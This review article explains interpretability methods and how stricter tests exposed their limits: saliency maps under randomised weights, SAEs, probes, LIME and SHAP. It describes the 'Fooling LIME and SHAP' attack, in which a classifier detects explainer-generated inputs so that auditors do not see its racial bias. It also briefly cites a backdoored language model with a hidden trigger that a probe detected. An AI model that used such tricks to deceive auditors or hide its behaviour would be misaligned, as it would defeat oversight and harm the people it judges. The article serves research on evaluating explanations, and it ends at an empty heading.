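# Recurring cycles of promise and disappointment in interpretability

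## What interpretability methods claim and how the claims are tested

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what neural networks compute and why they give the outputs they do. It exists because, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A network can read scans or write software well even when nobody, including its makers, can explain how.

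Mechanistic interpretability, one branch of the field, tries to describe a network's internal computation piece by piece. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats a common comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, where all the code is available but must be turned into something a person can follow. Other methods study how outputs depend on the input or the training data, without examining the network's internals.

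Since the mid-2010s, several of these methods have looked decisive on their first examples and then failed a stricter test. For instance, some techniques for highlighting the important pixels in an image highlighted much the same pixels after researchers replaced all of the network's learned weights with random numbers.

### A network small enough to read

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic. Imagine one that scores film reviews and looks for only two words. Let *g* be 1 if the review contains "great" and 0 otherwise, and let *n* do the same for "not". The network computes two intermediate numbers and then a score:

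$$A = \max(0,\; g - n), \qquad B = \max(0,\; g + n - 1), \qquad \text{score} = 3A - 2B$$

The review "great" gives A = 1 and B = 0, so the score is 3. "Not great" gives A = 0 and B = 1, so the score is −2.

A and B are neurons, and together they form a layer between the input and the output. The multipliers in the formulas (1, −1, 3, −2) are weights. Training sets the weights and constants such as the −1 in B, which then stay the same for every review. The values of A and B for a particular review are activations, which change with the input.

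Here it is easy to see that A responds to praise and B to praise that comes with a "not". A large language model does the same general kind of arithmetic with billions of weights, and nobody chose those weights to make the neurons meaningful. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each neuron also has a separate activation at every position in the text, and components called attention heads carry information from one position to another.

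### What each method produces and what people infer from it

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to an output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) describes a common method, which is to remove a part and subtract the new output from the old one. In "not great", deleting "not" changes the output from −2 to 3, so "not" gets a score of −5. Deleting "great" changes the output from −2 to 0, so "great" gets −2. A saliency map displays such scores over an image, often using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. LIME and SHAP are post-hoc explainers, which vary the input to a trained model and record the output without examining the model's internals. People take the scores to show which parts of the input the model based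 its decision on.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy is evidence that the activations carry information about the property. Many people have also inferred that the network uses the property to perform its task, but accuracy alone cannot show this.

To interpret a single neuron, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most, look for what these have in common, and give the neuron a label such as "French text" or "dog faces". They infer that the neuron detects that concept. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping sets of neurons for different concepts.

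Activation patching tests for causes by copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If A's value on "great" is copied into the run on "not great", the score rises from −2 to 1, so A contributes to the difference between the two scores. Ablation is a blunter test in which researchers remove or overwrite a part of the network and see what changes. By repeating these interventions, they can identify a circuit, a subset of the network's parts said to carry out one task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a limit of patching. Patching between a prompt about Italy's capital and one about France's finds the parts that make the answer Rome or Paris, but it misses the parts that make the answer a city, because both runs have that in common.

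A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent. For a list of activations *h*, the standard version learns a dictionary *D* and a set of latent strengths *z* that make the following quantity small on average:

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. People or language models then label each latent by reading the passages that activate it most. Researchers hope that the latents are the concepts the network computes with, separated out from the polysemantic neurons.

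Influence functions relate a model's output to its training data rather than to its internals. They use derivatives of the training loss to estimate how the output would change if one training example were removed or given more weight, without retraining the model. People rank the training examples by this estimate and treat the top ones as the source of the behaviour.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

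An explanation is plausible if it looks right to people and faithful if it matches what the network does. The usual reference for the distinction is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. They worry most about an explanation that persuades the judge but misdescribes the model.

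The film-review network shows that an explanation can be faithful and still look wrong. The score of −2 for "great" in "not great" is faithful because deleting the word raises the output to 0, but most people would suspect a bug if they saw a word of praise marked as negative. Sharkey and colleagues mention a less artificial case, in which image models recognise fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. A saliency map that highlighted the fingers would look like a failed explanation, even though it correctly showed part of what the model uses.

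Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts cannot supply the correct answer either, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. They are also wary of studies that measure how well people perform when given an explanation. Suppose a system highlights random ordinary words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had relied on.

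There is no right answer to check an explanation of a model against, even though every weight is open to inspection. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a model's decision process as "not directly observable". That is false in the sense that anyone with the weights can print every number in the calculation, but the numbers don't come with a description in terms people use. The labels in the data don't supply that description either. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that ought to determine a label from the features that actually moved the model's prediction. A faithful explanation has to report the features that moved the prediction, including any accidental correlation the model has picked up.

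Researchers can sometimes build test cases for which they already know the correct explanation. They compile a small program into a network's weights, or they generate artificial pictures of birds, remove a beak or a wing, and record how the prediction changes. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a known decision tree. These are the cleanest tests available, but the cases are artificial, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that work confined to toy models may encourage methods that fail on the systems people worry about. Published explanations of real networks are a less reliable standard. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that they can be subjective or incomplete.

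More than one explanation may also fit the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its title from a brain-imaging study that found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, describes a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal nodes and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone is enough to give the correct output for every input, so a circuit with only the first node, only the second, or both would pass as the explanation. A further experiment can distinguish them by holding the input at 0 and forcing each node to 1 in turn. The real network outputs 1 both times, and only the circuit with both nodes predicts that. An explanation is identifiable when the available evidence fits it and no incompatible rival. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments would rule out the rivals.

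Most testing is therefore indirect, and each test relies on its own assumptions about what a faithful explanation would do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states a minimum requirement, that a check must be capable of refuting the explanation. The checks that have done most to change opinion about interpretability methods are these:

- Run the same analysis on a network with random weights, a randomised control, to see what the method reports when the network has learned nothing.
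- Build a model whose real grounds for decision are known and see whether an explainer finds them, or compare what several explainers say about one prediction.
- Train a probe on arbitrary labels, or on a property that is useless for the network's task, and see how much of its accuracy survives.
- Look for a neuron's meaning again in a different collection of texts, and delete the neuron to find out whether the network needed it.
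- When a patch or an ablation changes the output, ask whether it acted through the route the network normally uses, and when it changes nothing, whether other parts have compensated.
- Remove training examples, train the model again, and compare the outcome with the influence estimate.
- Measure the part of a network's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct, which researchers call dark matter.
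- Give the method a practical task, sometimes with human users, and compare it with a baseline, the simplest method that could do the same job.
- Prove mathematically what a given kind of explanation can or cannot establish.

### The course of a typical episode

The cycles tend to follow the same pattern. Researchers introduce a method with a striking example, such as a neuron that tracks quotation marks. The method is easy to apply, so other groups adopt it and begin to base conclusions on it. Some years later, someone runs a test that the early work left out and finds that part of what the method seemed to show is an interpretability illusion, an explanation that passes the usual checks but doesn't reflect the network's computation. Researchers then either claim less for the method or design a new one. Sharkey and colleagues partly blame a habit of treating hypotheses as conclusions, which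 they say has been common in mechanistic interpretability.

The table outlines each family. Its years mostly come from the studies cited by Barez and colleagues, Sharkey and colleagues, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

| Method | First promise | Main correction |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2014: gradients show which pixels a classification depends on | 2018: some maps still look reasonable after the weights are randomised |
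| LIME and SHAP | 2016–2017: an explanation of any single prediction by any model | 2020: an adversary can build a model that produces misleading explanations |
| Probes | 2015–2017: a reading of what each layer represents | 2019: control tasks show that accuracy can come from the probe itself |
| Single-neuron readings | 2015: neurons that track quotation marks and brackets | 2021: the apparent meaning depends on which texts people look at |
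| Activation patching and circuits | 2020–2022: the parts of a network that cause a behaviour | 2023: other parts can compensate for a deleted one, and a patch can act through an unusual route |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023–2024: millions of readable latents in place of polysemantic neurons | 2025: SAEs find readable latents in random networks too |
| Influence functions | 2017: the training examples behind a prediction | Early 2020s: estimates for deep networks often fail to match retraining |

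The right-hand column is not a list of methods to abandon. Any explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong somewhere, and Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020 that researchers kept disproving methods by counterexample when no method could have passed. They wanted degrees of faithfulness, and a way to say when an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Degrees suit circuits, which are informative but incomplete explanations. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it describes.

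Corrections usually change what a method is claimed to show. Probes were once said to show what information a network uses, and are now said to show what information its activations contain, which is enough for some jobs. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on a language model deliberately trained to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appeared. A simple linear probe distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, though it did not explain how the misbehaviour worked. The survey also still recommends feature attribution for debugging and for a first look at a model. Other corrections led to new methods. Polysemantic neurons disappointed researchers who hoped to read networks one neuron at a time, and were the main reason the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

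## Tests on networks with random weights: saliency maps and sparse autoencoders

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so randomising them leaves no learned reasoning to explain. If an interpretability method gives much the same explanation for the randomised network as for the trained one, that explanation is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

The random-weights control works without a known correct explanation, because it only requires a case in which the explanation should change. For a linear model with output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient with respect to the inputs is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights always changes the explanation. In deep networks, some popular methods produced explanations that changed little when the weights were randomized.

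### Saliency maps that ignored the weights

The simplest saliency map for an image $x$ and a class score $S$ is the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$. Backpropagation computes it one layer at a time, from the output back to the pixels. Many image networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative, like A and B in the film-review network. Backpropagation passes a gradient through a ReLU only if the unit was active.

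Guided backpropagation adds a second condition and also discards negative gradients. If $R^{l+1}$ is the gradient that arrives from the layer above and $f^l$ is the unit's activation, the rule is:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Each bracketed factor is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gradient maps tend to be grainy, while guided backpropagation gives clean pictures in which the object's outline stands out.

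Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two tests on these and several other methods. In the first, they randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each stage they compared the new map with the original. Maps from gradients and from Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer, changed. Maps from guided backpropagation and from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, stayed almost the same even when no learned weights were left.

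Two other methods, integrated gradients and "gradient times input", gave mixed results. Both multiply a gradient by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in their saliency maps. After several stages of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. The signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately, but a display that shows only the size of each score hides this.

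For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images these networks did no better than guessing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but for a handwritten 0 they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, so a viewer would have had little reason to suspect the network. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

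They also ran the images through an edge detector, a standard tool that needs no model or training. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. People had judged the maps partly by whether they picked out the object, and an object's edges are in the image whatever the network has learned.

### Why the pictures survived

Nie, Zhang and Patel had analysed guided backpropagation mathematically earlier in 2018. According to Adebayo and colleagues, they showed that the method partly reconstructs the input image and that, under certain conditions, including random Gaussian weights, the picture it produces does not depend on the particular weights.

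Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the problem was much wider. They tested eight families of methods that replace the gradient with a modified rule, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In all but one, the maps were largely independent of the later layers, which matter most for telling classes apart. One version of LRP produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph.

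They proved why this happens for rules that pass back only positive contributions. Such a rule starts with a quantity of "relevance" at the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. Each division amounts to multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units and uses the same matrix:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

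If all the relevance starts on the first unit, it is split 0.70 to 0.30 one layer back. If it all starts on the second, the split is 0.40 to 0.60. After four layers the two splits are about 0.575 to 0.425 and 0.567 to 0.433, so the starting point barely affects the result. In the limit the product of the matrices has rank 1, so it sends every starting vector to a multiple of the same vector. Normalising the map for display then removes the remaining difference in scale. A research group had used a rule of this kind to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

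The exception was DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed too, as their theory predicted. Their theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because that method's extra filter makes the backward pass non-linear. They refer to Nie's analysis for that case. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such theories still explain the methods only one behaviour at a time.

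### Disputes over the test

Nobody in the ensuing debate defended explanations that ignore the model. The critics argued that a method could fail the test for other reasons.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task can affect the result of these tests. A picture from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, contains one digit on an empty background. A correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may well respond to the digit too, since there is nothing else to respond to. Similar maps from the two networks would then reveal little about the saliency method.

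They built tasks in which only part of each image determined the label. In one, each image paired a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with a photograph from another, such as a baboon, and the label depended only on the first. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed this version of the test. The evidence consists of example maps compared by eye, but it shows that the method's output can depend on what a network has learned. This is compatible with what Sixt and colleagues found, because a map can reflect early layers, which learn different things on different tasks, without depending on the final layer that chooses between classes.

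Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the test to rank methods. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, which ranked badly. A common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, includes this factor:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, so the factor is near zero and the maps count as very different. A method that returned random dots would therefore rank near the top. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient maps get an advantage unrelated to whether they are correct.

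Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising a network from the output downwards preserves much of its original computation. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, changing the later layers cannot make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. They also randomised one layer of a network with skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. The network's 1,000 class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

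Finally, Binder and colleagues ran a different test on three networks, blurring the patches that each method ranked highest and measuring how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and LRP clearly beat the gradient methods. This counts in their favour, but only to a limited extent, because blurring the main object will hurt most classifiers, so a method that merely finds the object can do well without reflecting anything about the classifier. They accept that an explanation should change when the model does, and recommend using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no check of whether it has changed.

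### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

In 2025, seven years after the saliency tests, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of the trained models and of several random versions, including some with the models' starting weights and some with weights redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of the trained ones.

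To measure how interpretable the latents were, the researchers had a language model describe each one, then use the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages activated it. Random and trained networks scored similarly, especially among the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control designed to fail, in which the network received new random noise for every occurrence of a word.

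That control suggests that the readable latents come from structure in the input. In a random network, the word "trainers" still produces the same input vector each time it occurs, so an SAE can dedicate a latent to it. Suppose an input vector is a sparse combination of dictionary entries, $x = Dz$, with most of $z$ equal to zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same sparse $z$ but a different dictionary. Random layers can therefore pass on structure already in the language. Heap and colleagues suggest, based on experiments with small networks, that random layers may also add structure, but they leave open which effect matters more.

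The average readability score did not capture a difference in kind between the latents. Those from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, at every depth. In trained networks, latents in later layers were less tied to particular words, and some, such as one for economic development, responded to a wide range of words while still matching their descriptions. Heap and colleagues state that SAEs may capture far more from trained models than from random ones. They first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to emphasize the metrics' failure.

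They also cite earlier comparisons with better results for SAEs. In a 2023 study of one-layer models, scores did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In another comparison, SAEs recovered much more about chess positions from trained networks than from random ones.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE and left the language model unchanged. They first tested whether SAEs find the right features when the true features are known. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200, and gave each SAE a dictionary of the same size as the list.

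When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data. One of these, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 features, while the fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features, and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the features that produced the data. The 7–9% range comes from the ICML abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*; an earlier abstract gave 9%.

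An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder gives each latent a direction to add to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Some SAEs had fixed random decoder directions, some had decoder directions that had to stay close to a random start (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), and some had a fixed random encoder. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma. The probing column is the accuracy of detecting a concept from a single latent, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing column measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering related facts.

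| SAE | Variation reproduced | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions close to a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random fixed directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random fixed encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the abstract, the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for readable descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. This somewhat overstates the baselines' performance, because the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. Across both language models, trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

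The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its directions have room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to the start. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, so this room to learn explains some of the result but probably not most of it.

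Their criticism of the metrics is better supported. In one Llama run, an SAE with random directions reproduced none of the variation and detected concepts at exactly chance level, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. The editing score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing fails the first test, passes the second and scores about 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

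### Chance findings, and findings that are real but unlearned

A simpler kind of error arises when researchers run many tests at once. If an SAE has 32,768 latents and none has anything to do with sentiment, about 1,600 will still correlate with it at the usual 5% significance level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the problem using BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and summarised each layer's activations by their main directions of variation. Several of these directions had a statistically significant correlation with whether the review was positive. A probe trained on the same random activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

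The standard remedy is a multiple-comparison correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. It should remove the scattered correlations, because each was weak. It does not remove an effect that is well above chance but no larger than a random network would produce. A random network still receives different inputs for "awful" and "superb", so a probe can detect sentiment from its activations even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment. More data would only make that result more statistically significant.

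The paper therefore proposes a different null hypothesis. Researchers would run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights, and count a finding only if the trained network's result clearly differs from the results on those copies. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also reset just one block of layers to test whether the effect depends on that block, or use a partly trained checkpoint to see whether the effect was already there earlier in training.

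*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies a statistical correction alone to SAEs. The study took the 512 most active latents from one layer of the smallest Pythia model and generated a "knockoff" for each, an artificial variable with the same pattern of correlations but no link to the labels. A classifier then predicted the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences from the latents and knockoffs together. Each latent's score is $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's. Useless latents should score below zero as often as above it, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive ones are flukes. With the expected share of false discoveries held to 10%, the method kept 129 of the 512 latents.

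The guarantee assumes that the latents are Gaussian, which fits poorly because SAE training pushes them towards zero. Enkhbayar also overinterprets the result when he calls the other 75% noise or spurious correlation, since a good latent for dates or French words would fail a sentiment test. Passing the test also doesn't show that the network uses a latent. A latent for the word "awful" in a random network would probably pass too, because the word is correlated with negative reviews.

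### What passing the control establishes

Passing the test shows that a method's output depends on at least some of the learned weights. Any explanation of what a network has learned must meet this condition, but it is easy to meet. Gradient maps turned upside down would pass exactly as well as the originals, even though they point to the wrong pixels. Passing also does not show which of two rival explanations is right if both change with the weights.

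Failing the test is more informative than passing it, but what a failure rules out depends on what stayed the same when the weights were random. Guided backpropagation's failure on ordinary photographs is a good reason not to use it to find out why a classifier chose one class over another, though its maps may still show what the early layers respond to. The SAE results are evidence against treating the average readability of latents as proof that a network has learned concepts. Even so, a latent that responds to the word "trainers" in a random network may still correctly describe what that network does with the word.

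## Models built to mislead and methods that disagree: LIME, SHAP and attention

LIME and SHAP use only a model's outputs. Randomising the model's weights changes those outputs, so the explanations will usually change too, and the random-weights control is unlikely to expose flaws in either method. Researchers have tested them in other ways, by building models whose actual basis for decisions they knew and by comparing several methods' explanations of the same prediction.

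### How LIME and SHAP score an input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. To explain one prediction of a model *f*, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words or greying out patches of an image, and records the output for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model *g* to those outputs, choosing the *g* that minimises:

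$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *x* is the original input, *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is a list of 1s and 0s recording which words or patches remain. The weight π falls as the distance *D* between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly. The term Ω keeps *g* simple, in practice by capping the number of features *g* can use. The coefficients of *g* are the scores.

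LIME's first results were good. On classifiers that used at most ten features for any prediction, it found over 90% of the features that mattered. In its best-known demonstration, it highlighted the snow behind a husky that a classifier had mistaken for a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues had trained the classifier to make this mistake by ensuring that every training photograph of a wolf had snow in it. They also warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

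Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The score of feature *i* is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, and *v(S)* is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The formula averages the change in expected output when feature *i* is added, over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

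The film-review network from the first section gives "great" a score of 3 and "not great" a score of −2. It gives 0 to "not" alone and to a review with neither word. If *v(S)* is the output after deleting the words outside *S*, the Shapley values for "not great" are:

| Order of adding words | Change from "great" | Change from "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "great", then "not" | 3 | −5 |
| "not", then "great" | −2 | 0 |
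| Average | 0.5 | −2.5 |

The two averages add up to −2, the network's output. Deleting one word at a time gave "great" −2 and "not" −5, because that method measures each word's effect only when the other is present. LIME can produce either pair of scores. If all four versions of the review count equally, its coefficients are 0.5 and −2.5, and as the weight on the empty review shrinks towards zero, they approach −2 and −5. So the sign of the score for "great" depends on how LIME weights the versions. All these scores describe the network correctly, but they measure different things.

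Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the difference between the output and a base value, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. This made SHAP look less arbitrary than LIME. But the theorem assumes a rule for the model's output when only some features are known, and most models cannot accept an input with missing values. A common approximation treats the features as independent and fills the gaps with values from other records, which can create impossible records, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

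### A biased classifier that passes inspection

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, which appeared at a conference in 2020, exploited these artificial inputs. They imagined a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier but must let regulators query it. One of their datasets was COMPAS, which covers 6,172 defendants in Florida. The attack has five steps:

1. Take a biased classifier *f*. For COMPAS, it predicted a high risk of reoffending for every African American defendant and a low risk for everyone else.
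2. Build a harmless classifier ψ that uses only a made-up feature unrelated to race.
3. Alter real records as the explainer would. For LIME, add random noise to every value. For SHAP, replace some values with typical ones from the dataset.
4. Train a detector to distinguish the real records from the altered ones.
5. Deploy a classifier that uses *f* when the detector labels a record real and ψ when it labels the record artificial.

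Real defendants then get the racist prediction, while most of the predictions the explainer uses come from ψ. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and its coefficient for the made-up feature went from 0 to 0.42.

Slack and colleagues repeated the attack with data on crime in 1,994 US communities, where *f* again used race, and on 1,000 German loan applicants, where it used gender. The table gives results on held-out records when ψ used one feature.

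| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME ranked the harmless feature first | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP no longer ranked race or gender first | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| Predictions matched *f*, LIME attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Predictions matched *f*, SHAP attack | 91% | 75% | 80% |

The last row weakens the result for SHAP. On the crime data, the disguised classifier differed from the biased one in a quarter of cases, so the attack hid the bias partly by reducing it. The attack was also less effective against SHAP when ψ used two features, removing race from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases. SHAP's scores must add up to the output, which tends to spread the credit over several features.

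LIME correctly described how the COMPAS classifier treated the inputs LIME generated, but a regulator needs to know how the classifier treats people. A much simpler check, running the classifier on real defendants and comparing its predictions by race, would have exposed it. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) points out that data on race or gender can be hard to obtain, which is one reason people turn to explanations. But race was one of the inputs in this experiment, so anyone with real records and access to the classifier could have made the comparison. This matters in practice because, as the same paper reports, companies use post-hoc explanations when assessing insurance risks and loans.

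The attack works only if its detector can tell real records from artificial ones. When it could not, both explainers ranked race first, so more realistic artificial inputs are one possible defence. *SHLIME* (2025) revisits the COMPAS attack to look for an explainer that can withstand it. Gradient-based explanations can also be manipulated. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from geometry to show that a model's outputs on real data do not determine its gradients in directions that lead away from the data. Suppose two inputs are always equal in real records. The model $x_1 + k(x_1 - x_2)$ then gives the same output on real records for every *k*, but its gradient is $(1+k,\,-k)$, so whoever builds the model can change the explanation by changing *k*.

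### Honest networks and altered images

Explanations can mislead even when the model wasn't built to deceive. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) left the network unchanged and searched for imperceptible changes to an image that would alter the saliency map but not the predicted class. In a photograph of a lorry, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above it. Even when they added only random noise, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average across 512 images. The maps mostly kept their overall shape under this noise, so the result gives more reason to distrust individual pixels than the general region.

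Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map. Let *h* be the map, *hᵗ* the map the attacker wants, and *g* the network's outputs. They searched for an altered image *x′* that minimised:

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2$$

The first term moves the map closer to the target, and the second keeps the outputs from changing. The method made a photograph of a dog produce the map of a cat, and it worked on all six explanation methods tested.

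Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attack by the shape of the surface formed by all the images that produce the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient without changing the output. Because ReLU units give the surface kinks, the researchers replaced these units with smooth functions when computing the map. This recovered the original maps and made new attacks harder, but the method then explains a smoothed copy of the network.

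Ghorbani and colleagues defended the methods they had attacked. They argued that a gradient map correctly measures sensitivity at a single image, both before and after the change, so the fragility is in the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead treats the manipulation as evidence that a model's outputs don't determine the explanation. Both can be right, because the gradient has a definite value at each image, but two images with the same prediction can have very different gradients. A sensitivity map therefore doesn't necessarily show the reason for the prediction.

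Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether explanations stay the same under a change that does not affect predictions. They took a digit classifier whose input pixels ran from 0 to 1, subtracted 1 from every pixel, and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. Gradient times input failed this test because it gives a pixel with value 1 and gradient 2 a score of 2 before the shift and 0 after it. Gradient and guided backpropagation maps did not change, although guided backpropagation fails the random-weights control on ordinary photographs. Integrated gradients passed when its reference image was black and failed when it was all zeros, so here too the explanation depended on what counts as an absent feature.

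### From rigged networks to ordinary ones

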